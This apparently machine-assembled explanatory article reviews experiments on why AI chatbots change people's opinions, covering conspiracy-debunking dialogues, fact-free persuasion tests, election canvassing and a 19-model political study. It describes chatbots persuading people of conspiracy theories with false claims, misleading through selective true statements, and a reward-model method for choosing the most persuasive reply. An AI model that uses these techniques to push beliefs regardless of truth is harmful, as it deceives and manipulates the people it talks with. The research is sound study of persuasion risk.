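# Why AI chatbots persuade people: factual style or superhuman skill

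## The two explanations and how persuasion is measured

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by processing a very large amount of it. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a large language model set up to hold a conversation. Since 2024, researchers have run experiments in which people exchange messages with a chatbot for several minutes about a contested topic, such as a tax or a conspiracy theory. The researchers instruct the chatbot to argue for one side, and afterwards people's opinions have, on average, moved towards that side. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reported that AI systems moved opinions further than expert human persuaders did.

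Why AI chatbots persuade people is disputed. The factual-style explanation is that they present relevant facts evenly, politely and patiently, so their persuasiveness depends on having good evidence. The superhuman-skill explanation is that they are better than any human at changing minds, whether or not what they argue is true. If the factual-style explanation is right, a chatbot is at a disadvantage when it argues for something false. If the superhuman-skill explanation is right, what a chatbot persuades people to believe depends mostly on who instructs it.

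### Who holds which view

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) lay out the reasoning behind the factual-style explanation in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. People are less gullible than many assume, and strong arguments move them more than weak ones do, which may be part of why mass persuasion is so difficult. True claims have more and better evidence behind them than false ones. Now that AI has made arguments very easy to produce, their quality should decide which side persuades people, and that would favour the truth. One can add that a chatbot has plenty of figures to hand and does not lose patience, whereas a human persuader usually has few and may. On this view, a chatbot persuades people in roughly the way a well-informed, even-tempered friend would.

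Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) offer a second version in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*. In the studies they reviewed, human messages were typically more vivid and emotional, while the models' texts relied on analysis and coherent information. They infer that models may do best when an argument depends on fact-based reasoning, and worse when it depends on empathy or an authentic story. Neither group commits to the whole explanation. Costello and colleagues present their version as one side of an open question, and Hölbling and colleagues base theirs on a qualitative reading of seven studies.

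The best-known statement of the other view is a social media post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and thought this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* page shows the post with a time stamp of 25 October 2023, and Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, reported it for Fox News the following week. Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has used similar language. In the abstract of a Cambridge talk, *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?: The Science of Superhuman Persuasion*, Hackenburg (2026) asked what happens "when machines can change minds better than we can".

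The argument for this view is that there is no obvious reason a model's persuasiveness should stop at the human level. Developers can also train a model to persuade during post-training, which follows its initial training on text, for example by favouring replies that changed minds in earlier conversations. Costello and colleagues point out that statements that only look factual may be enough to convince people. A persuader that doesn't have to be accurate could even have an advantage, because it can choose the most compelling argument imaginable instead of the most compelling true one.

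### What the two explanations are made of

Factual style has four parts that an experimenter can vary separately: evidence, truth, balance and a calm, patient tone. Evidence consists of statements that bear on the issue and can be checked, such as a figure or the result of a study. These are called fact-checkable claims, whether they are true or false. Truth is separate from both evidence and tone, since a chatbot can calmly cite an invented study. Balance means representing both sides. A chatbot that cites accurate statistics for one side and omits the inconvenient ones may leave the listener with a false picture. This is paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. In most persuasion experiments the chatbot is instructed to argue for one side, so full balance is absent by design and can hardly explain the effect. Tone is partly reflected in conviction markers, which are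 words that signal certainty or doubt, such as "absolutely" or "perhaps". Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, examined these words as a possible source of a model's advantage over people with money at stake.

Superhuman skill is three claims in one:

- AI changes minds more than the best humans do.
- It does so whether or not its position is true.
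- It works by techniques other than giving information, for example by telling stories, by casting a policy in the listener's own moral terms, or by fitting its argument to personal data about the listener.

None of these claims implies the others. A machine could beat every human debater using only true facts, so the first claim is compatible with the factual-style explanation. The second claim partly conflicts with it. If listeners respond to the look of evidence, invented evidence for a false position will persuade them too, and the explanation would be right about the role of evidence but wrong about the role of truth. Only the claim about other techniques contradicts the explanation outright.

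Persuasion through the sheer number of claims fits neither explanation well. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that models persuade mainly by filling a conversation with fact-checkable claims. They suggested that AI could therefore exceed even elite human persuaders, because it can "generate large quantities of information almost instantaneously". Claim density, which some papers call information density, is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. Throughput is how much text a persuader produces in a given time. A persuader that wins by throughput is using information, as the factual-style explanation holds, but the information need not be good. It also outdoes every human, though most people would not call writing quickly a skill at changing minds.

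In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues listed three possible reasons why making more claims might persuade people more. Each additional claim may add a little persuasion of its own. More claims may raise the odds that the listener hears the one argument they are receptive to. Or people may take a long list of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. The first two explanations are compatible with a listener who thinks about evidence, while the third is closer to a trick, even if every argument on the list is true.

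The press has presented the two explanations as rivals. The Decoder's report on the 2025 experiments, *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information*, contrasted Altman's phrase with the researchers' emphasis on volume. The contrast is sound for techniques, but it does not contradict Altman's forecast that AI would out-persuade people, which volume alone could make true. Hackenburg has spoken of superhuman persuasion and traced it to information.

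### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from variations on one experimental design. In the 2025 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, UK adults recruited online passed a short writing test, gave some details about themselves and were randomly assigned a political issue. They rated their agreement with three statements on that issue, each from 0 to 100, and explained their opinion. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to talk with a model instructed to persuade them or to a control group. The conversation lasted between two and ten turns. Afterwards, everyone rated the same three statements again and learned what the study was about.

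The persuasive effect is the shift in average agreement on the 0–100 scale, usually measured against the control group and reported in percentage points (pp). In an invented example about a tax on sugary drinks, one participant rates the three statements 40, 50 and 45 before the chat (an average of 45) and 55, 60 and 62 after it (an average of 59), a shift of 14 points. Across everyone who talked with the persuading chatbot, the average rises from 46 to 57. In the control group it rises from 46 to 48, perhaps because the questions themselves made people think about the tax. The persuasive effect is 57 − 48 = 9 pp. The before-and-after change of 11 points includes two points that the chatbot did not cause.

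In practice chance rarely produces two groups with the same starting average, so researchers fit an equation to the individual ratings:

after = a + b × before + c × treated

Here "treated" is 1 for people who talked with the persuading chatbot and 0 for the control group, and c is the persuasive effect. If b is 0.8 and the treated group happened to start at 47 instead of 46, the estimate falls from 9 to 9 − 0.8 = 8.2 percentage points.

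An effect of 9 pp is an average shift, not the share of people who changed sides. It could come from everybody moving 9 points, or from three people in ten moving 30 points and the rest not moving. Relative comparisons can add to the confusion, because a chatbot with an effect of 11 pp is 22% more persuasive than one with an effect of 9 pp, and a headline may give either the 11 pp or the 22%. When a study includes human persuaders, they are assigned a separate group of participants. If the humans shift opinion by 5 pp and the chatbot shifts it by 9 pp, the AI's advantage is 4 pp.

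The measured effect also depends on the control group. An active control group chats with an AI about an unrelated topic, so comparing against it removes any effect of chatting itself. Hackenburg and colleagues used one in 2026. Costello and colleagues had no control group, because earlier experiments of the same type had found almost no change in belief among people who talked with the AI about another topic. Their figures are therefore changes in belief from before the conversation to after it.

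Participants who leave partway through can also distort the result. If those who dislike being argued with quit early, those who remain will look easier to persuade. In the 2025 experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after random assignment. Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their analyses assuming that none of the dropouts had changed their minds, and the main results held. Participants may also guess what the researchers want and answer accordingly, which is a harder problem. An active control does not remove this problem, because people who discussed a harmless topic have nothing to guess.

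### Counting and checking the claims

To find out whether facts persuade people, researchers have to count the factual claims in tens of thousands of conversations, so they automate the work. In the 2025 experiments, OpenAI's model GPT-4o read 668,823 chatbot messages and extracted 466,769 fact-checkable claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and the researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50.

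Two professional fact-checkers tested the program by checking 198 of the messages by hand. Their claim counts correlated with the program's at 0.87 and their accuracy ratings at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking and spacing. That is good agreement, but it leaves some room for error. A program that always found twice as many claims as a human would still correlate perfectly. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, and Hackenburg and colleagues chose them to spread evenly from no claims to ten and from inaccurate to accurate, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample would. The program also used GPT-4o to check messages from several models, including GPT-4o itself, so it could miss an error if the persuader and the checker had both learned the same false information.

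The number of claims found in a conversation depends on how a study defines a claim. Costello and colleagues, who used a different search-based model from Perplexity AI, first found 35 claims per conversation, but many were context, hedging or commentary. When they kept only concrete empirical claims relevant to the belief in question, 12 or 13 remained. They also counted a claim as false only if it scored below 40. A claim that scores 45 is therefore inaccurate in one study but not false in the other, so claim counts and accuracy rates are safer to compare within a study than between studies. Checking statements one at a time also can't detect paltering, because each statement is accurate on its own.

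### What each explanation predicts

Four kinds of test can distinguish between the two explanations. The first forbids the chatbot to use facts. The second has it argue for something false and compares the effect with that of arguing for something true. The truth advantage is how much more persuasive the true position is, other things equal. Costello and colleagues looked for this advantage by having models argue against a conspiracy theory (debunking) or for it (bunking), and found that bunking can work. The third test limits the chatbot to messages as short and slow as a human's, and the fourth keeps the facts but changes the tone. The table also has a column for the volume of claims, which is a serious candidate explanation in its own right.

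| Test | Factual style | Superhuman skill | Volume of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts removed | Most of the effect disappears | Much of the effect remains, through other techniques | The effect shrinks with the number of claims |
| A false position | The effect is clearly smaller, because good evidence is scarce | The effect is about as large as for a true position | About as large if the chatbot may invent claims, smaller if it may not |
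| Human-length messages | AI loses the part of its lead that came from giving more facts | AI keeps its lead over humans | AI loses its lead |
| A changed tone, same facts | The effect falls when calm and courtesy go | No firm prediction: a skilled persuader would choose the tone to suit the listener | Little or no change |

A useful variant of the test with a false position adds a truth constraint, which instructs the model to use only accurate arguments. If a chatbot loses its power to promote falsehoods under this constraint, then a good part of that power came from invented evidence. That would be evidence against the idea that AI can talk people into anything by technique alone, but it would not support the idea that truth wins by itself, since somebody has to impose the constraint.

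The test with human-length messages is the hardest to interpret. Short messages contain fewer facts, so the factual-style and volume explanations would account for a smaller effect equally well. Telling them apart would also require knowing how persuasive short messages are when they contain better facts.

### The evidence up to 2025

Measurements available by mid-2025 gave little support to Altman's forecast. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, early AI systems were no more persuasive on average than human communicators. A debating machine described in 2021 could not match the rhetorical performance of professional debaters.

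OpenAI ran its own comparison with r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about four million members where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it. The *o3 mini system card*, a 2025 document on the safety tests of a new model, describes the method. OpenAI collected posts with persuasive human replies, had its models reply to the same posts, and asked human evaluators to grade the replies from 1 to 5. From 3,000 gradings, it calculated the probability that a randomly chosen model reply was graded higher than a randomly chosen human one, and called this the model's percentile. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th percentile. OpenAI set the threshold for "clear superhuman performance" well above the 95th percentile, and concluded that o3-mini persuades at a human level but does not outperform top human writers.

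A model that beats a randomly chosen reply 95 times in 100 may still lose to the best few commenters, so meeting that bar would not establish that AI beats the best humans. The evaluators also judged only how persuasive a single reply looked. Nobody recorded whether the evaluators' own opinions changed, which is what the standard experiment measures. The choice of forum may also favor the models. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *slightly super persuasion will do*, suspected that r/ChangeMyView attracts people who expect to change their minds through reasoned debate and well-researched arguments, which is the kind of writing that models do well.

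The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues pooled experiments that compared models and humans directly. Their search, which ended on 22 May 2025, found seven eligible studies with 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons, on models from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between the AI and human groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. The pooled value was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If the standard deviation were 25 points on a 0–100 scale, AI would be ahead by half a point, a difference that chance could easily explain.

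Hölbling and colleagues estimated that about three quarters of the variation between the comparisons reflected real differences rather than sampling noise, so AI probably did better than humans in some settings and worse in others. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. When the researchers analyzed the AI model, topic and format in one equation, conversations did better than single messages by about half a standard deviation, but they were estimating five effects from 12 data points and warn that the equation may fit noise. The meta-analysis supports the conclusion that AI was about as persuasive as humans on average, across mostly older models and mostly one-way messages. Later experiments with newer models, full conversations and much stronger human opponents produced different results.

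## What happens when the chatbot may not use facts

Researchers have studied what happens when a chatbot may not use facts mainly in conversations about conspiracy theories, which seem like a difficult test for the factual-style explanation. Many psychologists have held that people adopt these theories to satisfy a need, such as a need for control or certainty, and that evidence can therefore do little to change their minds.

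### The 2024 conspiracy dialogues

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The analysis excluded anyone who rated it below 50.

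The researchers then randomly assigned participants to talk with GPT-4 Turbo about either the theory or something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. In the first group, the model received the participant's reasons as the opening message, along with an instruction to persuade them out of the belief. It could therefore answer those reasons instead of rebutting the theory in general. Conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

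The two experiments involved 2,190 believers. Belief fell by 16.8 percentage points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Nearly three quarters of those who discussed their theory still ended at or above the midpoint. The psychologist Robbie Sutton made this point in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* and added that the longings that led people to these beliefs remain.

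When the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months, average belief had not measurably moved back toward its original level. Even if the 14% of participants who did not answer the follow-up had all returned to their old rating, the effect would still have been 12.7 percentage points.

A later experiment with a different model found a less durable effect. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet talk with Americans who endorsed such a theory, and measured an effect of 13.1 percentage points. They estimated that 49% of it remained after about five weeks. But the people who had talked with Claude did not relapse much. Their average belief fell from 82.3 to 67.4 and then rose to 70.3. The effect shrank mostly because the control group's ratings drifted down on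 their own.

The exact figures in the 2024 paper are under review, and *Science* has attached an expression of concern to it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the paper and the published analysis code applied the screening criteria differently, and a mistake in merging code added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand gave the journal a corrected analysis and say that its results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The journal was still evaluating that analysis when the notice appeared. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments. Together with the Claude experiment, these mean that the evidence for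 the basic effect does not depend on the flawed dataset.

The 2024 paper left open why the dialogues worked. In each one, the chatbot was informative, courteous, patient and attentive, so any of these qualities could have been responsible.

### Eight versions of the same conversation

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4, changing one feature at a time to separate the features' effects. They randomly assigned 1,290 people who believed a conspiracy theory to eight versions. The table gives the fall in belief from before to after the conversation, on the 0–100 scale, with its 95% confidence interval.

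| Version | What changed | Fall in belief (points) | AI words per conversation | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: a close copy of the 2024 dialogue | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) | 1,226 | 26.5 |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI had to inform, with no instruction to persuade | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) | 1,340 | 33.4 |
| Concise | The AI had to be as brief as it could while still persuading | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) | 588 | 17.7 |
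| Overt | Participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) | 1,254 | 27.5 |
| Adversarial | Participants learned that they would be debating the AI | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) | 1,262 | 28.0 |
| Abstracted Summary | The statement that participants rated left out their specific evidence | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) | 1,229 | 27.0 |
| Belief-First Rating | Participants rated their belief before explaining their evidence | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) | 1,258 | 28.9 |
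| No Facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) | 829 | 7.2 |

Seven of the eight versions reduced belief by about 9 to 14 points, while the No Facts version reduced it by 3.8. After adjusting for starting belief, the researchers estimated that removing facts reduced the effect by 7.2 points, with a plausible range from 2.8 to 11.4. The ban therefore removed between a quarter and all of the chatbot's effect, most likely about two thirds. The share of participants who crossed from the "true" side of the scale to the "false" side fell from 16.5% to 5.7%.

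It is hard to say whether the fact-free chatbot persuaded anyone, because this experiment had no control group. A 2025 preprint of *Just the facts* called the result a null effect, while the 2026 version reports a small but statistically significant fall in belief. In a second experiment, with 903 participants and the newer model GPT-5.2, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who had chatted about an irrelevant topic. If the same drift occurred in the first experiment, the fact-free chatbot caused only 2 or 3 points of the 3.8-point fall. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two samples and two models.

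The second experiment also tested whether conversation was necessary. Some participants read a single message that answered their stated reasons, and they could not reply. Their belief fell by 10.3 percentage points more than the control group's, compared with 13.1 points for the full dialogue. The single message had an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect, with a range from 58% to 101%, so wearing people down over several rounds or building a relationship with them can't account for much of that effect.

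The similar results for the other versions call for more caution. Each comparison in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the baseline effect. For each factual version, the researchers estimated a probability of 97% or more that it kept at least half of the baseline effect. Telling people about the AI's aim could still weaken the effect by 2 or 3 points undetected. The result supports the narrow conclusion that none of these other features is necessary for a large effect.

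### What the ban took away

The No Facts restriction was broader than its name suggests. The prompt forbade rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations and all other reason-based persuasion, though it still required the model to make clear that it believed the theory was false. A human persuader under these rules could not cite a statistic, point out a contradiction or suggest a more ordinary explanation for a suspicious event. The experiment therefore compares argument with no argument, and does not show how much of the loss came from missing facts and how much from missing logic.

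The model used stories, analogies and sympathy instead. It compared conspiracy theories to a game of telephone or a magic trick, and in nine out of ten first messages it asked participants to think of the people affected by the events, such as the first responders on 9/11. In an automated count, the fact-free conversations averaged 0.7 specific empirical claims, such as that the Apollo flag had a horizontal rod holding it out, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

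A few participants still changed their minds dramatically. One participant's belief that the government was hiding the truth about UFOs fell from 85 to 10 after a message about how stories grow as people retell them. The model also didn't always follow the ban. It gave a believer in an ancient secret society the fairly good argument that if even a few friends struggle to keep a secret, a global group would struggle to keep one for centuries. Some of the remaining 3.8 points may come from reasoning like this.

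Length doesn't explain the weak result. The fact-free chatbot wrote about a third less than the baseline version, but the Concise version wrote even less and was no less persuasive. Coherence is a more serious worry. When asked to explain their ratings, 24.1% of the persuaded and unpersuaded participants in the No Facts group complained that the chatbot had been off-topic or superficial, compared with 4.3% in the other groups. And 12.9% did not notice that it disagreed with them and wrote as though it had confirmed what they already thought, compared with 7.5% in the other groups. The sample messages make these responses plausible. One answered a participant who had just listed details of the Kennedy assassination by proposing to leave those details aside and consider the role of stories in our lives.

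So the ban on facts also made the chatbot worse at holding a relevant conversation. A chatbot that stayed on topic, engaged with the person's reasons and told a well-chosen story might have done better. The superhuman-skill explanation requires persuasive technique to produce much of the effect, and the techniques GPT-4 used could not do that. But GPT-4 had no special training in persuading people without evidence, and a model with practice might find better techniques.

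In the Claude experiment on antisemitic theories, Rabb and colleagues included a group that received no counterarguments and was told only that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy theory. The full dialogue reduced belief by 9.3 pp more than this notice did and by 13.1 pp more than an unrelated chat did, so the notice alone reduced belief by about 4 pp more than the chat. That is close to the effect of GPT-4's stories and sympathy, although the two experiments used different theories and models.

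That group also helps test whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. A notice calling the belief dangerous makes the desired answer obvious. If people were only trying to please the researchers, the notice should have worked nearly as well as the dialogue.

### Facts that answer the person

Facts seem to persuade less when they aren't tailored to what someone believes. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 American adults in the days after the July 2024 assassination attempt on Donald Trump. Some Democrats thought the attempt was faked, and some Republicans suspected an inside job. Talking with a model reduced these beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with participants who either read a static fact sheet or discussed something irrelevant. According to New Atlas'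 *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the fact sheet used in this line of research listed 15 pieces of information with citations.

Facts may persuade when they address a person's own reasons. The single-message result fits this reading, since that message was tailored and kept most of the effect without any back-and-forth. But in the assassination experiments, the chatbot not only tailored its facts but also asked questions that prompted people to examine their reasoning, and admitted when nobody yet had enough information to draw a conclusion. Investigators knew little at that stage, so the chatbot had relatively few facts to draw on. It still persuaded people by a modest amount, though it was allowed to use reasoning.

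Costello and colleagues found another sign that relevance matters more than quantity. The Concise chatbot made a third fewer claims than the baseline version, yet belief fell by slightly more, if anything. The Just-the-Facts chatbot made the most claims and was no more persuasive than the rest. Extra claims brought no visible gain between roughly 18 and 33 per conversation, which counts against a simple version of the idea that volume persuades. However, the margins of error are wide enough to allow a modest gain, and the Concise chatbot also made more claims per hundred words.

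### Patience and courtesy

The same experiments offer some evidence on whether persuasion needs a calm, polite delivery in addition to facts, because the altered prompts changed the chatbot's manner as well as its content. GPT-4o rated the first message of each conversation on 16 persuasion strategies, which the researchers reduced statistically to five families: facts and evidence, sources and experts, rapport, stories, and appeals to harm and empathy. The rapport family included patience and looking for common ground.

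The No Facts chatbot persuaded far less than the baseline chatbot, although it scored the same on rapport. The Just-the-Facts chatbot was as persuasive as the baseline, even though it scored 1.4 standard deviations lower on rapport. These results count against the part of the factual-style explanation that credits a patient manner.

The researchers also checked which strategies were associated with larger changes in belief. Each additional standard deviation in the use of facts and evidence was associated with a further fall of 4.9 points, and each in the use of sources and experts with a further fall of 3.2 points. The associations for the other three families of strategies were close to zero. These are correlations, and the model may have used more evidence when the person was easier to persuade or the theory easier to refute. Participants' explanations were consistent with this pattern.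 Outside the No Facts group, about a third mentioned evidence, logic or an answer to their doubts, though some also praised a polite or patient tone.

None of these chatbots was rude. Even the Adversarial version used the baseline prompt, and only the instructions to participants called the conversation a debate. Testing the effect of tone would require a chatbot that gave the same facts unpleasantly. Rand described unpublished work of this kind in The Wall Street Journal's *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories*. A neutral chatbot and an affirming one did equally well. A condescending one did somewhat worse, but only when people knew they were talking to an AI. If these results hold up, courtesy helps mainly by not putting people off.

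### What resistant participants said

Another group, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), analyzed the public transcripts of the 2024 dialogues, looking at the people the chatbot failed to persuade. Their paper, *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, reports that resistance was central among the participants most invested in their theory, and that it often concerned the chatbot's character more than its evidence. Some dismissed the chatbot as gullible or naive. One wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another said they were less quick than the chatbot to accept official sources as proof of transparency.

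Wardle and colleagues argue that experiments may attribute an effect to the quality of an argument when it depends on how people see the speaker. The randomized design partly addresses this concern. Participants in the Baseline and No Facts groups read the same description of the AI as neutral and non-judgmental, so their expectations before the first message should have been the same on average. The gap between the two groups must therefore come from what the chatbot wrote.

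But participants also form an impression of the chatbot as they talk to it. It may seem evasive or simple-minded if it answers a detailed list of suspicions with an analogy about magic tricks, and competent if it cites how steel melts. Facts could then persuade partly by making the chatbot seem knowledgeable, even if the participant never weighs them closely. The No Facts comparison cannot separate this effect from the persuasive effect of the facts themselves.

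Trust in AI makes some difference, but even less trusting people changed a good deal. Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with the two from 2024 and found an effect of 10.8 pp among people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below the mean and 17.5 pp among people one standard deviation above it. In a separate experiment, reported in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found comparable effects when participants believed they were talking to a human expert.

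### From conspiracy theories to elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., *Nature*, 2025) tested chatbots that canvassed for candidates in the 2025 Canadian national election and the Polish presidential election. According to Costello and colleagues, the chatbots were dramatically less persuasive when they could not make factual claims. Facts might be expected to matter less in choosing a candidate than in judging a conspiracy theory, because the choice also depends on values and party loyalty. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, so evidence can contradict it directly.

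The result extends the pattern to two countries outside the United States and to a subject where people have reasons besides evidence for their opinions. Costello, Pennycook and Rand co-wrote the paper, so the result is not an independent confirmation. The question about coherence applies here too. A chatbot that can't make factual claims can say little about a candidate's record, so the ban on facts may again make it vague as well as uninformative.

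### Whether the facts have to be true

In all these experiments, the researchers varied whether the chatbot used factual claims, but not whether the claims were true. For the 2024 dialogues, a professional fact-checker examined 128 claims from a representative set of conversations and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. Listeners could have responded to the claims' accuracy, for example because the claims fitted with other things they knew, or equally to their precision and relevance, which an invented claim can imitate.

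The 2024 experiments included one small natural test. In 1.2% of cases, the participant named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret program of mind-control experiments, and the chatbot still had instructions to argue against it. Belief in these true conspiracies did not fall detectably, and the difference from the false ones was statistically significant. The factual-style explanation predicts this result, because the evidence supported the participant's belief. However, the estimate for the true conspiracies was extremely imprecise, with an interval from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. It is also unclear whether the model failed to persuade these people or declined to deny a documented event.

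A persuader willing to make false claims would not face that limit. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the chatbots that convinced people made false claims, which the researchers had to correct afterwards. The large loss in the No Facts group could therefore mean that persuasion depends on having good evidence, or only on sounding as though the chatbot has some.

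## What made 19 models more or less persuasive

In political experiments published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues let the models argue freely, unlike the No Facts chatbot, which could use neither evidence nor reasoning. They varied the model, its training, the technique in its instructions and the information it had about the listener, and measured how much more persuasive each change made the model.

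The three experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025. They involved 42,357 people, some of whom are counted more than once in the published total of 76,977 participants. Nineteen models argued for positions on 707 British political issues, in conversations that averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

### Conversation against a single message

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message from a model and could not reply. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 pp, and a conversation with it moved opinion by 2.9 pp more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the message moved opinion by 6.9 pp and a conversation by 3.6 pp more. Each message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation with the same model, compared with 79% for a single tailored message in the conspiracy experiment. A conversation usually contains much more than 200 words, so its larger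 effect could come from the back-and-forth, the longer case, or both.

The GPT-4o conversation's advantage over the message had also nearly disappeared a month after the first experiment. The conversation's effect had fallen from 8.8 pp to 3.2 pp, and the message's from 6.1 pp to 3.0 pp.

### Size and training

The researchers measured a model's size by the amount of computation that went into its initial training. To isolate the effect of size, they took ten open models, which anyone can download and modify, and gave them all the same basic training in conversation. The smallest moved opinion by 1.2 pp and the largest by 8.7 pp. They then fitted a line to the results:

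persuasive effect = a + b × log₁₀(computation)

The logarithm rises by 1 each time computation grows tenfold, so b is the gain from each tenfold increase. It was 1.8 pp for the ten open models and 1.6 pp for all the models together. At 1.6 pp per tenfold increase, a hundredfold increase would add 3.2 pp.

Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, size did little to predict persuasiveness (the estimate of b was 0.3 pp, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 pp, compared with 10.5 pp for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 pp for xAI's Grok-3, although outside estimates suggest that both of those models are considerably larger. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the March one, moved opinion by 8.6 pp. In a direct comparison, the two versions differed by 3.5 pp, more than the line predicts for a hundredfold increase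 in computation.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute that gap to post-training. OpenAI discloses too little about its methods for outsiders to tell which change made the newer version more persuasive, or whether anyone intended it. All of these models predate the summer of 2025, so applying the line to current models means extrapolating.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. One method was to train open models further to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This increased persuasion by 0.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

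The other method, reward modeling, worked better. It uses a second model as a judge. The researchers took 56,283 conversations with known outcomes, cut each one off after every turn, and trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the full one would be. They also trained the judge to predict the person's next message and ratings of the conversation, which helped keep it from fitting quirks of the training data.

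During a live conversation, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies to each message. The judge scored every draft based on what had worked before, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. Suppose a participant objects that a congestion charge would hurt poor drivers. One draft describes a discount for people on low incomes, another gives figures on air quality, and a third asks how the participant travels to work. If the judge predicts final agreement of 61, 58 and 55, the participant reads about the discount. This selection does not train the persuading model.

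Reward modeling added 2.3 pp to the open models' average effect of 7.3 pp. The largest gain went to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, whose effect rose from 5.9 to 9.0 pp. The paper's abstract reports this gain as a 51% improvement. Hackenburg and colleagues note that it made the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Reward modeling added only 0.6 pp to the commercial models' average effect of 9.8 pp, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the reward model to find a much more persuasive one.

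These gains support one part of the superhuman-skill explanation, the idea that developers can train a model to persuade without telling it how. They do not show how far such training could go, because the judge compared only drafts written under the same instructions. A system that could also choose between techniques might do better.

### Eight ways to argue

In every persuasive conversation, the model received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The basic instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. The table compares the other seven with the basic one, averaged over all three experiments. It also gives the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation in the third experiment.

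| Instruction | What the model had to do | Effect relative to basic (pp) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with new facts, studies and expert opinion | +2.3 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Use any of the other techniques | +1.4 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.3 | 12.8 |
| Social norms | Show that similar people agree | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
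| Storytelling | Tell personal stories about other people | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the issue to the listener's own values | −0.8 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask, listen and reflect before arguing | −1.5 | 2.4 |

The basic instruction moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points and the information instruction by 10.6, which is 27% more. But in the first set of conversations, which covered ten issues, the debate instruction moved opinion about half a point more than the information instruction.

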